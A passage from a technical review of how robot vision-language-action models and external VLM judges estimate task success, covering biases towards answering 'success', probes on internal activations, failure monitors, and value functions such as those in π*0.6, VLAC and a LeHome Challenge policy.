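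A correct judgment about one movement isn't enough to predict how the attempt will end. In Du and colleagues' data, GPT-6 Astra completed the task in 75.1% of attempts with no failed commands and in 40.3% of those with one or two. After one missed grasp, a judge should therefore lower its estimate a lot, but not to zero. How much depends on how well the particular policy recovers, so the judge again needs information about the policy.

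The model controlling the robot can also miss its own failures. Of all the grasping failures, 9.5% were commands from GPT-6 Astra to keep lifting or carrying an object it had already lost.

MotorMind has a similar problem with claims that a step is finished. Li and colleagues first tested several VLMs on 80 yes-or-no questions about whether a robot had completed a step, using images from LIBERO. GPT-6 Astra was right 82.5% of the time and Qwen3.8-Flash-Next 65%. When asked whether a movement had brought the robot closer to its goal, they scored 76.25% and 55%, so the smaller model was barely better than guessing. In full attempts, claiming completion too early was a major cause of failure, though choosing the wrong object or location was more common.

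MotorMind tries to catch such claims by sending the before and after images to the same VLM in a separate role, with a prompt stating that it does not have to agree with the robot. Removing this check lowered the success rate from 66.7% to 60.0%, but the test has only 30 different tasks, so the drop could be due to chance. The system also uses measurements from the gripper, which can show that the robot has lost its grip before any VLM processes the images.

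Speed is also an obstacle. GPT-6 Astra took 8.7 seconds per question in Li and colleagues' tests, while a falling bottle reaches the floor in less than half a second. *Hide-and-Seek in Trajectories* (Park, Li and colleagues, 2026) compared a VLM monitor, Qwen3-VL 8B, with a small detector trained on OpenVLA's internal activations and the outcomes of its attempts. The monitor judged each step using all the images so far.

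| Monitor | Balanced accuracy | Time per step |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL 8B | 0.712 | 2.343 seconds |
| Trained detector | 0.843 | 0.001 seconds |

The VLM was 13.1 points less accurate than the detector and more than 2,000 times slower. Part of the accuracy gap may come from how Park and colleagues combined the VLM's answers. They counted an attempt as a failure if the VLM reported failure at any step, so false alarms accumulate. If it wrongly reported failure at 2% of the steps, independently each time, it would reject $1 - 0.98^{50} \approx 64\%$ of successful attempts lasting 50 steps. Requiring several failure reports in a row might have worked better. Unlike the VLM, the detector had also learned from this policy's successes and failures.

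### Perception errors and a bias towards "success"

A VLM can wrongly report success because it can't see that the bottle is loose, or because it answers "success" whenever it is unsure. The difference matters because a bias is much easier to correct. Signal detection theory, a standard way to analyse yes-or-no judgments, separates the two. Let $H$ be the share of successes that the judge calls successes, and $F$ the share of failures that it also calls successes. If the judge's evidence follows a normal distribution with the same spread for successes and failures, its ability to tell them apart is

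$$d' = z(H) - z(F)$$

where $z$ is the inverse of the standard normal distribution function. Suppose one judge has $H = 95\%$ and $F = 50\%$. Its balanced accuracy is 0.725 and its $d'$ is about 1.64, so demanding stronger evidence before it says "success" could raise its accuracy to 0.79. Another judge with $H = 60\%$ and $F = 40\%$ scores 0.60 and has no bias to remove. It needs better evidence.

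Navasardyan and colleagues read some of Gemma 4 31B's reasoning and found signs of a bias toward answering "success". The reasoning often mentioned the uncertain detail, but the model answered "success" anyway. After one failed stacking attempt, its reasoning included the question of whether there was any reason to believe the attempt had failed, and the answer it gave was no. Its wrong answers came with longer reasoning than its right ones, so too little reasoning doesn't explain the errors. Navasardyan and colleagues read only a small share of the errors, without a fixed procedure, and do not present this as a statistical result. Not every model showed this bias, since RoboFAC almost always answered "failure".

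Memmel, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *D&A*, call the tendency confirmation bias. They showed GPT-5.3 a video of a robot folding a shirt, told it the robot was unfolding the shirt, and asked for a progress score at each moment. The model wrote a short program that measured how much the picture changed between frames, so any movement would have counted as progress, even in the wrong direction.

They address this by having the VLM describe the video before judging it. One call lists the relevant and irrelevant objects in the scene. A second call describes what happens to those objects without seeing the instruction, so the instruction can't bias the description. A third call uses the description and the instruction to define what success would look like, then scores each moment against that definition.

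To see which parts helped, they measured how well the final scores ranked good, mediocre and failed attempts. They used a version of Kendall's tau, which is 1 for a perfect ranking and −1 for a reversed one.

| Method | Ranking score |
|---|---|
| Ask for progress directly | 0.486 |
| Write down what success looks like first | 0.561 |
| Describe without seeing the instruction | 0.343 |
| Both, without the list of objects | 0.457 |
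| Both, with the list of objects | 0.626 |

Writing down what success looks like improved the ranking even though the video stayed the same, so poor images can't explain all of the errors. Hiding the instruction made the ranking worse until Memmel and colleagues added the list of objects, because without the list the description often left out things that mattered.

The probability that a vision-language model (VLM) gives to a single word can also fail to distinguish success from failure. TOPReward uses as its score the probability that a VLM gives to "True" when asked whether the video matches the instruction. In a test with a real robot, it gave high scores both when the robot picked up a banana, as instructed, and when it picked up a toy ice cream cone instead.

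There is also good evidence of perception errors. Navasardyan and colleagues had Gemini 3 Flash mark the part of the picture that would decide the outcome, then judge the attempt again from a crop of that region. Using the crop corrected 223 answers and made 160 correct answers wrong, and balanced accuracy rose from 0.773 to 0.797. The model and the question were the same, so the gain came from a better view. Balanced accuracy rose from 0.693 to 0.800 on one set of simulated scenes, but only from 0.567 to 0.591 on the assembly tasks.

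The two problems can also occur together. In one recording, the robot dropped an apple on the way to a bowl. Gemma 4 31B reported that the apple was clearly visible in the bowl, but the bowl was empty. It may have misread the picture, or the instruction may have led it to expect an apple there.

There is evidence that several general-purpose VLMs are biased towards answering "success", especially when the result is ambiguous, and that better prompts reduce this bias. But the evidence doesn't show that the bias causes most errors. On tasks that depend on fine contact, the models mostly seem to lack the visual information they need, and changing the prompt can't supply it. D&A's descriptions may even lose some visual information, because exact distances and positions are hard to put into words.

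D&A also needs a recording of the whole attempt, so it can't be used before the robot moves. The nearest equivalent would be having the VLM describe the scene before it is given the instruction, then list what the robot would need to do to succeed. That might stop the VLM from overlooking a missing bottle, but it would still have no information about how often this robot drops bottles.

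## Information about success in the model's internal activations

An outside VLM has no record of how a particular robot performs. There is a simple argument that the robot model has no information about its chances of success either. A useful estimate requires information about how attempts turn out, but demonstrations are nearly all successes, and the imitation loss has no term for the outcome. By this argument, training gives the model nothing to report, and restoring its language would only let it state a made-up number.

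*Temporal Difference Calibration in Sequential Tasks* (Francis-Meretzki, Mutti and colleagues, 2026) shows that even when a model imitates perfectly, its action probabilities can understate its chance of success. The model in the paper's example always succeeds but gives one of its actions a probability of only 50%, because that choice doesn't affect the outcome. Similarly, a robot arm may be able to go around a glass on either side.

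The activations of a model trained by imitation may still contain information relevant to its chance of success. To choose the next movement, the network has to work out where the bottle is, whether the gripper is holding it and which stage the task has reached. These facts also affect the chance of success, although imitation doesn't teach the model to connect them with an outcome.

### How a probe works

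To train a probe, researchers run the frozen robot model on recorded attempts and save its activations at one layer. They then fit a small formula that predicts a label, such as the outcome, from those activations. For a linear probe, the formula is

$$\hat{y} = w^\top h + b$$

where $h$ is the list of activations, often thousands of numbers, $w$ gives each of them a weight, and $b$ is a constant. Ridge regression, a common way to fit such a probe, chooses $w$ and $b$ to minimise

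$$\sum_i \left(y_i - w^\top h_i - b\right)^2 + \lambda\lVert w\rVert^2$$

The first term is the prediction error. The second penalises large weights, which makes it harder for the probe to memorise incidental details of particular recordings. The robot model's own weights stay fixed. The researchers test the probe on recordings not used to train it.

An accurate probe shows that a simple formula can extract the information. It doesn't show that the robot model has worked out anything about success. The network computes $h$ from the observation $o$ and the instruction $\ell$, so $h$ can't contain more information about the outcome $Y$ than they do:

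$$I(h; Y) \le I(o, \ell; Y)$$

A picture of a bottle on the floor already shows that the robot failed, and almost any network that processes the picture will preserve some of that information. A fair test therefore has to include, for comparison, networks that have never controlled a robot.

An accurate probe also doesn't show that the robot model uses the information. One way to check is to remove the probe's direction from the activations,

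$$h' = h - \frac{w^\top h}{\lVert w\rVert^2}\,w$$

and see whether the robot behaves differently. *Not All Features Are Created Equal* (2026) applies this check to probes that predict movements. *Encoded but Not in Control* (2026) looks at a related gap in π0.5 and another robot model, GR00T N1.7. It keeps the scene the same, changes the instruction from picking up the ketchup to picking up the milk, and tests whether a probe can identify the new target. If the probe finds the milk but the arm reaches for the ketchup, the information is present without controlling the movement.

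### Predicting success from a frozen model

Zhang, Nie and colleagues (2026), in *What Frozen VLAs Already Know About Success*, trained linear probes on 1,400 recorded attempts at LIBERO-Goal tasks, some successful and some failed. The recordings contain 311,719 frames. Every frame of a failed attempt has a target of 0. In a successful attempt of length $T$, the target for the frame at step $t$ is

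$$v_t = 0.99^{\,T-1-t}$$

so it rises to 1 at the end. A frame 100 steps before the end has a target of about 0.37. The target therefore mixes two things, whether the attempt succeeds and how soon, and the probe's output is not a probability of success.

The table shows $R^2$, the share of the variation in the target that the probe explains. Always predicting the average would score 0. For networks with several layers, the scores come from the best layer.

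| Features | $R^2$, new attempts at familiar tasks | $R^2$, unseen tasks |
|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA | 0.76 | 0.55 |
| π0.5 | 0.74 | 0.55 |
| DINOv2, an image network | 0.69 | 0.51 |
| CLIP, an image and text network | 0.67 | 0.51 |
| Random projection | 0.56 | 0.39 |
| π0 | 0.30 | 0.07 |
| Robot's joint and gripper state | 0.20 | 0.11 |
| Share of the attempt completed | 0.03 | 0.03 |

The internal activations of OpenVLA and π0.5 contain information about success, which contradicts the conclusion of the simple argument. But DINOv2 and CLIP, which are not robot models, score almost as high, and even an untrained random projection gets more than two thirds of the way to the robot models' scores on unseen tasks. π0.5's best score came from its vision encoder, before the language model had processed anything. Most of this information seems to come from the picture rather than from anything the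 models learned by controlling robots. All the networks also processed the same recordings, so the scores can't show whether a model has information about its own attempts that other networks lack.

A probe could score well just by recognising late frames, because most successful attempts at these tasks end within 150 steps, while failures can run to 300. Zhang and colleagues therefore compared pairs of frames from the same task and the same step, with targets at least 0.2 apart. The main π0.5 probe gave the higher score to the frame with the higher target in 94.2% of 4,605 pairs. Ten probes with different layers and random seeds averaged 92.2%. With randomly swapped labels, accuracy fell to about 50%.

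The task and the step number can't explain this result, but 94.2% is not the accuracy of predicting success, because a pair can consist of two successful attempts. At step 80, an attempt that will finish at step 90 has a target of 0.91, and one that will finish at step 150 has a target of 0.50, so identifying the faster attempt counts as a correct answer. The pairs also come from all stages of an attempt, and some failures may already have been visible.

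The probe's response to the instruction is less convincing. Zhang and colleagues replaced the instruction but kept the picture. A good success estimate should usually fall after this change, because the robot is no longer doing what the instruction says. One probe gave the original instruction a higher score in 54% of pairs overall, but the figure was 91% on the wine-rack task and only 9% on the task of opening the top drawer.

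The researchers then used the probe to choose π0.5's movements. At each decision, π0.5 generated 16 possible action sequences. A simulator tried the first five actions of each, and the probe scored the resulting view. If any sequences completed the task, the system picked the one with the highest probe score from that group. Otherwise, it put the probe's score and the simulator's reward on the same scale, added them, and picked the sequence with the highest total.

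| Task | π0.5's usual choice | Random choice from 16 | Choice guided by the probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Push the plate | 26.7% | 33.7% | 44.3% |
| Put the bottle on the rack | 35.7% | 36.0% | 44.0% |
| Open the middle drawer | 38.7% | 37.3% | 39.3% |

On the plate task, success rose from 26.7% to 44.3%, but choosing at random accounts for seven points of that 17.6-point gain. The guided method also used information about which sequences completed the task in the simulator, and none of the three methods used that information without the probe. The probe therefore can't be credited with the whole gain. The gain does show that π0.5 can generate better movements than it normally does. Each attempt at the plate task took about eight minutes, compared with 22 seconds for π0.5 alone.

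### What action training adds

The comparison with DINOv2 and CLIP does not show whether learning to act adds any information about success. *Progress Probes P²* (Bhardwaj, Duan and colleagues, 2026) provides the most direct evidence by comparing probes on π0.5 with probes on its backbone, PaliGemma.

Their probes train on successful demonstrations only, so they need no outcome labels. For each moment, the label is the share of the demonstration still to come, $\zeta_t = 1 - t/T$. While the robot works, a monitor compares the probe's estimate $\hat{\zeta}_t$ with the share that would normally remain by that time:

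$$s_t = \hat{\zeta}_t - \left(1 - \frac{t}{\mu}\right)$$

Here $\mu$ is the average length of a successful demonstration. If demonstrations take 100 steps on average, 40% of the task should remain at step 60. If the probe estimates that 70% remains, the score is 0.3, and a high enough score triggers an alarm.

Bhardwaj and colleagues fine-tuned π0.5 on 5,000 demonstrations of ten simulated tasks and tested the monitor on 300 successful and 300 failed attempts at six of those tasks. They also trained probes on Robometer, a four-billion-parameter vision-language model that had learned to judge progress from robot videos.

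| Activations from | $R^2$ for progress | AUROC for failure |
|---|---|---|
| π0.5 | 0.83 | 0.93 |
| PaliGemma | 0.69 | 0.88 |
| Robometer, fine-tuned on these tasks | 0.76 | 0.81 |
| Robometer | 0.63 | 0.61 |

The probe on π0.5 did better than the one on PaliGemma on both measures, and with 600 attempts the gap in AUROC is probably not due to chance. Bhardwaj and colleagues suggest that learning to predict actions produces activations that better reflect when the policy is starting to fail. If so, action training adds useful information about an attempt to the activations, even though it often destroys the model's ability to answer questions. Nobody seems to have measured both effects on the same version of π0.5.

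A simpler explanation may be that π0.5 processes these images better because it had already trained on thousands of demonstrations from this simulator, while PaliGemma had not. Fine-tuning Robometer on recordings of the tasks raised its AUROC from 0.61 to 0.81, which shows how much familiarity can matter. The fine-tuned Robometer still did worse than π0.5, but it had only 600 recordings to learn from. A better control would be to train PaliGemma on all the same images as π0.5, using a task that doesn't involve actions.

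Even if action training added this information, it is about how far the task has progressed. The probe was trained only on successful attempts, so it has no data on how often π0.5 drops a bottle. It also can't give a useful estimate before the attempt. The score compares how much of the task remains with how much should remain. At the start both are the whole task, so the score is close to zero whatever the robot's chances are. With the alarm set to go off in 5% of successful attempts, the monitor detected none of the failures in the first quarter of an attempt, 19% by halfway and 64% by the end.

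The probe detected failures about as well as methods trained on failures. One of these was *SAFE* (2025), a small network trained on a robot model's activations from successful and failed attempts. The table gives AUROC for whole attempts in simulation and for individual moments on a real robot.

| Monitor | Simulation, all tasks | Simulation, unseen tasks | Real robot, all tasks | Real robot, unseen tasks |
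|---|---|---|---|---|
| Progress Probes | 0.909 | 0.900 | 0.78 | 0.81 |
| SAFE, simpler version | 0.930 | 0.896 | 0.73 | 0.60 |
| Robometer | 0.779 | – | 0.70 | – |
| Robometer, fine-tuned | 0.922 | – | 0.75 | – |

An "unseen" task is one that π0.5 had trained on but the monitor had not. The real-robot test has only 20 attempts per task, and the advantage there is smaller than it looks, since the plain average of the six task scores is 0.72 for Progress Probes and 0.70 for fine-tuned Robometer. On pouring coffee beans, Progress Probes scored 0.26, worse than guessing. Beans can spill even when the arm moves normally, and a few spilled beans take up little of the picture.

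Robometer has a separate output for the probability of success. Its AUROC in simulation was only 0.51, although this output is mainly meant for judging the end of an attempt.

### What outcome labels add

Progress probes can detect that something is wrong, but converting that signal into a probability of success requires a record of how often such attempts fail. Three methods use outcome labels, which mark whether each attempt succeeded, in different ways.

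*SAFE* trains a failure detector on the robot model's internal activations. Averaged over four combinations of robot model and simulator, the detector's AUROC was 0.81 on familiar tasks and 0.78 on unseen ones, so some of what it learns about failure applies to more than one task. For π0, it reached 0.73 on unseen tasks, although Zhang and colleagues found almost no information about success in π0's activations. The two studies used different tasks, targets and types of probe, so a low score from one linear probe is weak evidence that the information is missing.

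Huang and colleagues use outcome labels for only two parameters. Most of their method measures how familiar the robot's situation is, compared with successful demonstrations. They give every demonstration frame a random list of +1s and −1s and train a small network to predict the list from the robot model's activations. A situation that occurs once can get its own list, but one that occurs $n$ times gets $n$ conflicting lists, and the best prediction is their average. The expected square of each number in that average is

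$$\mathbb{E}\left[\left(\frac{1}{n}\sum_{r=1}^{n} c_r\right)^{2}\right] = \frac{1}{n}$$

where each $c_r$ is +1 or −1. Situations common in the demonstrations therefore produce small outputs, and rare ones produce large outputs. Platt scaling then turns this score into a probability of success, using attempts with known outcomes.

For π0.5 on LIBERO, this method distinguished failures from successes with an AUROC of 0.876. A linear predictor that learned all its weights from the outcome labels reached 0.731, perhaps because π0.5 fails too rarely to provide many examples of failure. Always predicting the average success rate gave a lower calibration error than this method (0.017 against 0.062), but its AUROC was 0.5, no better than chance.

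Those results come from attempts already under way. Before the arm moved, the method's Brier score for π0.5 was 0.082. Always forecasting 91.3%, the success rate in that test, would have scored about 0.079. Huang and colleagues instead took their constant forecast from the success rate in a separate set of attempts, and it scored 0.094. The first picture seems to add little to knowing how often π0.5 usually succeeds, at least on these familiar tasks.

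Francis-Meretzki and colleagues change how a predictor learns from the labels. *SAFE* trains every step of a failed attempt towards "failure", including the steps before anything went wrong. Their method trains each prediction $f_t$ towards the next one, and only the last towards the actual outcome $y$:

$$\mathcal{L} = \sum_{t=1}^{T-1}\left(f_t - f_{t+1}\right)^2 + \left(f_T - y\right)^2$$

During each update, the method treats $f_{t+1}$ as fixed. If the prediction is 0.7 before a grasp slips and 0.4 afterwards, training lowers the 0.7 towards 0.4. Other attempts in which the grasp holds raise it again, so it should settle near the average of the later predictions. This is temporal-difference learning, a standard way to estimate the value function in reinforcement learning. When the only reward is 1 for success, the value function is the probability that this policy will succeed from the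 current state.

They tested temporal-difference learning on a Franka arm controlled by π0-FAST, using the same activations and the same kind of network as one version of *SAFE*. On unseen tasks, it raised AUROC from 0.57 to 0.68 and lowered the Brier score from 0.288 to 0.215, compared with the original training. Half of the attempts succeeded, so a constant forecast of 50% would have had a Brier score of 0.25, which is better than the original training's score but worse than that of temporal-difference learning.

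However, when Francis-Meretzki and colleagues tested a predictor trained on OpenVLA's attempts in simulated LIBERO tasks on OpenVLA controlling a real WidowX arm, AUROC fell to 0.54, close to the 0.5 expected from chance.

Predicting a failure is also harder than recognising one that has already happened. Podolinsky, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Failure Prediction and Classification in Vision-Language-Action Models via Calibrated Latent Probing*, counted only alarms that came no later than the failure. They measured the share of failures caught in time, averaged over false-alarm rates from 0 to 40%. Random alarms would score about 20% at most. With π0.5 on LIBERO-10, a version of *SAFE* scored 75.5% on familiar tasks and 34.9% on unseen ones. Their own probe, trained only on what happens before a failure, scored 75.1% and 47.9%. On unseen tasks with a real robot, it scored only 25.8%.

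### Elapsed time, task identity and familiarity

A probe can appear to predict success when it only detects something correlated with success. The most serious possible confounder is elapsed time, because simulators usually stop an attempt when the robot succeeds but let failing attempts run until time runs out. *Paraphrase Consensus Is Not Self-Consistency* (2026) reports that successful LIBERO-Spatial attempts took a median of 13 planning steps and failed ones 28, and that step count alone separated them perfectly (AUROC 1.000). Any score that takes the maximum over a whole attempt benefits from this difference, because longer attempts have more chances to produce a high value.

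This affects Progress Probes, whose score for a whole attempt is such a maximum and rises with elapsed time by design. But time can't be the whole explanation, because the probe on the original Robometer used the same formula and reached only 0.61. The difference between π0.5 and PaliGemma must therefore come from their activations. Huang and colleagues also give their network the step number. Without it, the Brier score for π0.5 during an attempt worsened from 0.067 to 0.088. They argue that the same situation, such as an open gripper, means different things before and after a grasp. But if they measured halfway through each attempt's own length, failed attempts would have been measured at later steps, and the step number would have partly revealed the outcome.

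One remedy is to compare only attempts that are still running at the same step. Another is to cut all attempts at a task to the length of the shortest, as Francis-Meretzki and colleagues did for AUROC. They didn't need to do this in their Franka test, because all attempts at a task lasted equally long. Task identity can't explain the Franka result either, because every task had 30 successes and 30 failures. This test's AUROC of 0.68 is lower than many of the figures from simulation, but it is better evidence that the activations contain information about the outcome. However, the predictor's input still covered the whole attempt, including the result.

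The familiarity of a scene is a more legitimate signal, because many robot models fail when an object is in an unusual place. But a robot can also fail in a familiar scene. *VLA-FAIL* (2026) describes failures in which the robot model's activations stayed close to its training data, and a detector based on distance from that data missed them. Such a detector could also miss a failure when the robot uses a familiar grasp on a slippery bottle. The link between familiarity and success also changes with the setting, and Huang and colleagues refitted their two calibration parameters for every shifted version of LIBERO.

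### Why decodable information may never reach the answer

These experiments show that an action-trained model has something to report, because its activations contain information about how an attempt is going. A camera would also provide most of this information, and before the arm moves, the activations contain less information about what will happen. But in each case researchers trained a probe on labels to connect the activations to success or progress, and the robot model has no access to the probe's weights.

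The language head would need a link of its own. When someone asks a yes-or-no question and compares the head's scores for the two words, the result is

$$\log\frac{\hat{p}}{1-\hat{p}} = z_{\text{yes}} - z_{\text{no}} = (W_{\text{yes}} - W_{\text{no}})^\top h$$

where $W_{\text{yes}}$ and $W_{\text{no}}$ are the rows of the head's matrix for the two words, and $h$ is the network's last internal state. This has the same form as a linear probe, but its weights come from training on text and not from outcomes. It can give a good estimate only if "yes" minus "no" happens to pick out the part of $h$ that distinguishes successes from failures. Two unrelated directions in a space of 2,048 dimensions, a typical size for these models, have a cosine similarity of only about 0.02, so a match by pure chance is unlikely.

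Asking the model "Will you succeed?" creates another obstacle because it changes the input. The probes read activations that the model produces while choosing a movement. When the model processes the question instead, the information about success may not reach the position where the answer begins.

Even before action training, a model's activations seem to contain more information about success than the model can state. Navasardyan and colleagues found that PaliGemma 2 did no better than guessing when they asked it whether finished attempts had succeeded. A probe on the original PaliGemma, combined with a clock, reached an AUROC of 0.88. The size of the gap is uncertain because the models and attempts were different and the probe was trained on data from the tasks. Still, to make a robot model's answers reflect what a probe can find, developers would probably have to train those answers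 on the results of its attempts, not just repair the damage to its language.

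## Training a robot model to predict the outcome of its own attempts

Several teams have trained networks on the outcomes of robot attempts, usually to improve the robot rather than to inform its owner. In reinforcement learning, a robot practises a task and repeats the movements that led to better results than expected, so some network has to predict the expected result. Such a prediction counts as the robot stating its own chance of success only if it meets four conditions: the network that controls the robot makes the prediction, the network outputs it through its language head, the training labels record both success and failure, and those labels come from the network's own attempts. No published system seems to meet all four.

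### A separate network that predicts the result

π\*0.6 is a robot model that folds laundry, assembles boxes and makes espresso. Amin, Aniceto and colleagues (2025), in *π\*0.6*, trained it alongside a second network, called a value function, that predicts how an attempt will end. Both networks started from versions of the VLM Gemma 3. The policy's backbone has four billion parameters and the value function's has only 670 million. Because the weights are separate, the value function is an outside observer, though one that has trained on this policy's attempts.

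People label each attempt as a success or a failure, and a program converts the label into rewards:

$$r_t = \begin{cases} 0 & \text{if the attempt succeeds at step } t \\ -C_{\text{fail}} & \text{if the attempt ends in failure at step } t \\ -1 & \text{at every other step} \end{cases}$$

Here $C_{\text{fail}}$ is a large constant. In a successful attempt, the future rewards add up to minus the number of steps still needed, and in a failed one to a much lower number. The program rescales these totals to lie between −1 and 0. The value function divides that range into 201 bins and gives each a probability, much as a language head does with words. Training raises the probability of the bin containing the attempt's actual total.

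The system uses these predictions to find movements that went better than expected. For example, the value function might predict 300 more steps and then, 50 steps later, predict 200 more. The predicted number of remaining steps fell by 100 in only 50 steps, so those movements have an advantage of +50. During training, the policy receives the text "Advantage: positive" or "Advantage: negative" as part of its input. On the robot, it receives the positive version, which makes it favour the better movements. The policy does not output any text about the quality of its movements.

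Amin and colleagues first trained the value function on tens of thousands of hours of demonstrations. They then ran the policy, added its attempts and some human corrections to the data for each task, and retrained the policy and the value function. The value function's predictions therefore describe a mixture of human operators, earlier versions of the policy and the current one.

The method more than doubled successful completions per hour on the espresso task and the harder laundry task, and roughly halved the failure rate. There is much less evidence about the predictions themselves. Amin and colleagues plot the predicted value over individual episodes, and it falls when the robot makes a visible mistake. Their two quantitative measures are completions per hour and success rate, which don't show whether a particular prediction was right.

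### Why an expected cost is not a chance of success

Averaging the 201 bins gives an expected cost, which mixes the chance of success with speed. As an illustration, suppose success costs 100 steps and failure costs 1,000. A robot with a 65% chance of success has an expected cost of

$$0.65 \times 100 + 0.35 \times 1{,}000 = 415$$

A slow robot that always succeeds in 415 steps has the same expected cost, but someone deciding whether to let a robot handle a wine bottle would want to know which of the two it was.

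If every success took exactly 100 steps, the owner could calculate the chance of success from the value of 415: (1,000 − 415) / (1,000 − 100) = 65%. In practice, the time to success varies and nobody knows it in advance.

The 201 probabilities contain information that is lost in the average. An accurate value function would put 35% of the probability on failure for the first robot, and all of it on success after 415 steps for the slow robot. The probability placed on failure therefore estimates the chance of failure, provided that the penalty is large enough to keep slow successes out of the same bins. This estimate would still need a calibration test before anyone relied on it.

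*DistAL* (O'Mahoney and Havoutis, 2026) makes the related criticism that this kind of value function ranks states mainly by how far along the task they appear, so a weak grasp and a secure one can receive the same value. A perfect value function would give them different values. With the costs above, a grasp with a 60% chance of success has an expected cost of 460, and one with a 95% chance has an expected cost of 145. But the network has to learn this difference from outcomes that come much later, which *DistAL* describes as a noisy and indirect signal.

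The rebuilt value function replaces the constant penalty for each step with a measure of how unfamiliar the camera image is, and keeps the large penalty for failure. Across LIBERO-10 and seven types of changed conditions, the average success rate rose from 77.2% to 78.4%. But the new value mixes unfamiliarity with failure, so it is even harder to interpret as a chance of success. The unfamiliarity score also detected failures poorly when the robot handled a pen lid, which often slipped from a correct grasp. Its AUROC for individual moments was 0.56, close to chance.

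### Progress written as text

*A Vision-Language-Action-Critic Model for Robotic Real-World Reinforcement Learning* (Zhai, Zhang et al., 2025) describes VLAC, a VLM that outputs either movements or judgments as text, depending on the prompt. When prompted for a movement, VLAC writes distances and angles, such as "x: -47mm, y: 19mm". When given two images and an instruction, it writes a number for how much closer the second image is to the goal than the first, which is negative if the second is further away.

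The labels for these numbers come from the order of the frames in a demonstration. For frame $i$ of a demonstration with $T$ frames, and another frame $\Delta t$ later, the label is

$$c_{i,\,i+\Delta t} = \frac{\Delta t}{T-i}$$

In a demonstration of 100 frames, going from frame 20 to frame 60 covers 40 of the remaining 80 frames, so the label is 50%. If the two frames come in the opposite order, the label is negative. The training data include more than 4,000 hours of people and robots performing tasks. Zhai and colleagues treat every demonstration as successful and efficient.

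VLAC's training data includes examples of no progress, which are labeled zero because the two images are nearly identical or the instruction belongs to a different demonstration. VLAC also learned to classify whether a task is finished, using frames from the first 80% of a demonstration labeled "no" and frames from the last 5% labeled "yes". None of these labels measures how often VLAC itself succeeds.

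The researchers tested the judgments by comparing the model's estimates of progress with the order of the frames, playing each video forwards and backwards. The combined score is 1 if the estimated progress always follows the order. With a reference demonstration in the prompt, the eight-billion-parameter VLAC scored 0.89 on successful robot videos and 0.44 on failed ones. The lower score on failures makes sense because a failing robot doesn't progress steadily. But the two averages don't show how many failures VLAC would detect. For example, a video of a robot that carries a bottle smoothly to the rack and then drops it could still score highly.

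The larger model also did better than the two-billion-parameter version. Without a reference demonstration, its estimates had a correlation of 0.76 with frame order in successful videos played forwards, compared with 0.46 for the smaller model.

A single VLAC model can both act and judge, but the experiments in which robots practised used two models. The smaller version controlled the arm, and the larger one judged its progress and decided when it had finished. The arm's success rate rose from about 30% to about 90% within 200 attempts on four tasks, though each measurement used only ten trials. The smaller model had an extra output that predicted future reward as a number rather than text.

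### One model for actions and steps remaining

In *Self-Improving Embodied Foundation Models*, Ghasemipour, Wahid and colleagues (2025) trained a single model to choose movements and predict how many steps remain. They started from PaLI, a three-billion-parameter vision-language model, and represented actions as tokens in the same way as RT-2. The text prompt specifies whether the model should output an action or the number of steps remaining, both as tokens.

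The training data are demonstrations. If a demonstration reaches its goal at step 80, the correct answer at step 50 is 30. For an observation $o_t$ and a goal $g$ reached at step $t'$, training minimises

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{steps}} = -\,\mathbb{E}\left[\log p_\theta(t'-t \mid o_t, g)\right]$$

alongside the usual imitation loss. The model gives a probability to each possible number of steps, and the average of this distribution is

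$$d(o,g) = \mathbb{E}_{p_\theta}\left[\text{steps remaining} \mid o, g\right]$$

Ghasemipour and colleagues use this average in two ways. They define the reward for a movement as the reduction in the expected number of steps, and they count the task as complete when that number falls to a small threshold $s$:

$$r_t = d(o_t,g) - d(o_{t+1},g), \qquad \text{success}(o,g) = \mathbf{1}\left[d(o,g) \le s\right]$$

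For example, a movement that reduces the estimate from 30 steps to 28 earns a reward of 2. If the robot then drops the object and the estimate rises to 45, the reward is −17. No one has to write a separate reward formula for each task. The threshold detected success much more reliably than a version of the model trained to answer the yes-or-no question directly.

Some plotted examples show how detailed the predictions can be. In a simulated task, two arms had to insert a peg into a socket. When the socket began to slip from one gripper, the change was barely visible in one camera view and invisible in the others, but the predicted distribution widened immediately, with some probability on a quick recovery and the rest spread over longer times. Once the socket had slipped out completely, the probability of a quick recovery disappeared.

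After training on demonstrations, the robots practised. A frozen copy of the model supplied the rewards and determined when an attempt had succeeded, while another copy controlled the robot and kept learning.

| Task | Success before practice | Success after practice |
|---|---|---|
| Pushing blocks, real robots | about 62–63% | about 87–88% |
| Pushing a banana, real robots | about 63% | about 85% |
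| Pushing blocks in simulation, after training on real robots | about 22% | about 59% |

The demonstrations had no bananas, so both the movements and the predictions had to generalise. VLM pretraining seems important for this. In simulation, Ghasemipour and colleagues also tried reward models whose vision and language parts had been pretrained separately. Policies trained with these reward models did worse, even when those models had learned from four times as many demonstrations.

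This is close to a robot model assessing its own situation, but the model predicts the demonstrator's performance rather than its own. Ghasemipour and colleagues show that $-d(o,g)$ is the value function of the policy that produced the demonstrations, which in most of their data was a person. If people usually recover a dropped peg in 20 steps, the model will predict about 20 steps, even if the robot never manages it. The model also can't answer "never", because every training example reaches its goal.

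Ghasemipour and colleagues say the lack of failures in the data is a limitation and suggest training the predictor on labelled robot attempts. With those labels and an extra answer for "never", the same output could express a chance of failure.

### A policy that predicts its own success

The nearest existing example comes from a competition in folding clothes. Larchenko (2026), in *Learning to Fold*, describes the policy that won the simulation round of the LeHome Challenge, with a success rate of 79.6%. It started from π0.5 and learned to predict its own success while it practised. An extra output, the success head, computes

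$$\hat{P}_t = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(w^\top q_t + b)}}$$

where $q_t$ is the internal state of a token that can read the camera images but not the robot's joint positions. Each practice attempt provides a label, $y = 1$ for success or $y = 0$ for failure, and training minimises

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{success}} = -\,y\log\hat{P}_t - (1-y)\log(1-\hat{P}_t)$$

The best possible output under this loss is the true chance of success, so the number isn't mixed with speed.

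The formula resembles a probe's, but here the loss also changes the backbone. *V-VLAPS* (2026) prevents this by training a small value network on a frozen policy, and *Direct Experience World-Model Optimization* (2026) does so by blocking the gradients from its value head.

Larchenko's policy meets three of the four conditions but doesn't use language. It has no text input, so nobody can ask it a question, and its estimate comes from the success head.

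The head also needed several corrections. Training deliberately showed the policy its better movements more often, which would have biased the success estimates, so Larchenko weighted each example to cancel this selection. Failed attempts also ran on after successful ones had stopped. As a result, most images of an almost finished fold came from failures, and the head learned to predict failure just before a success.

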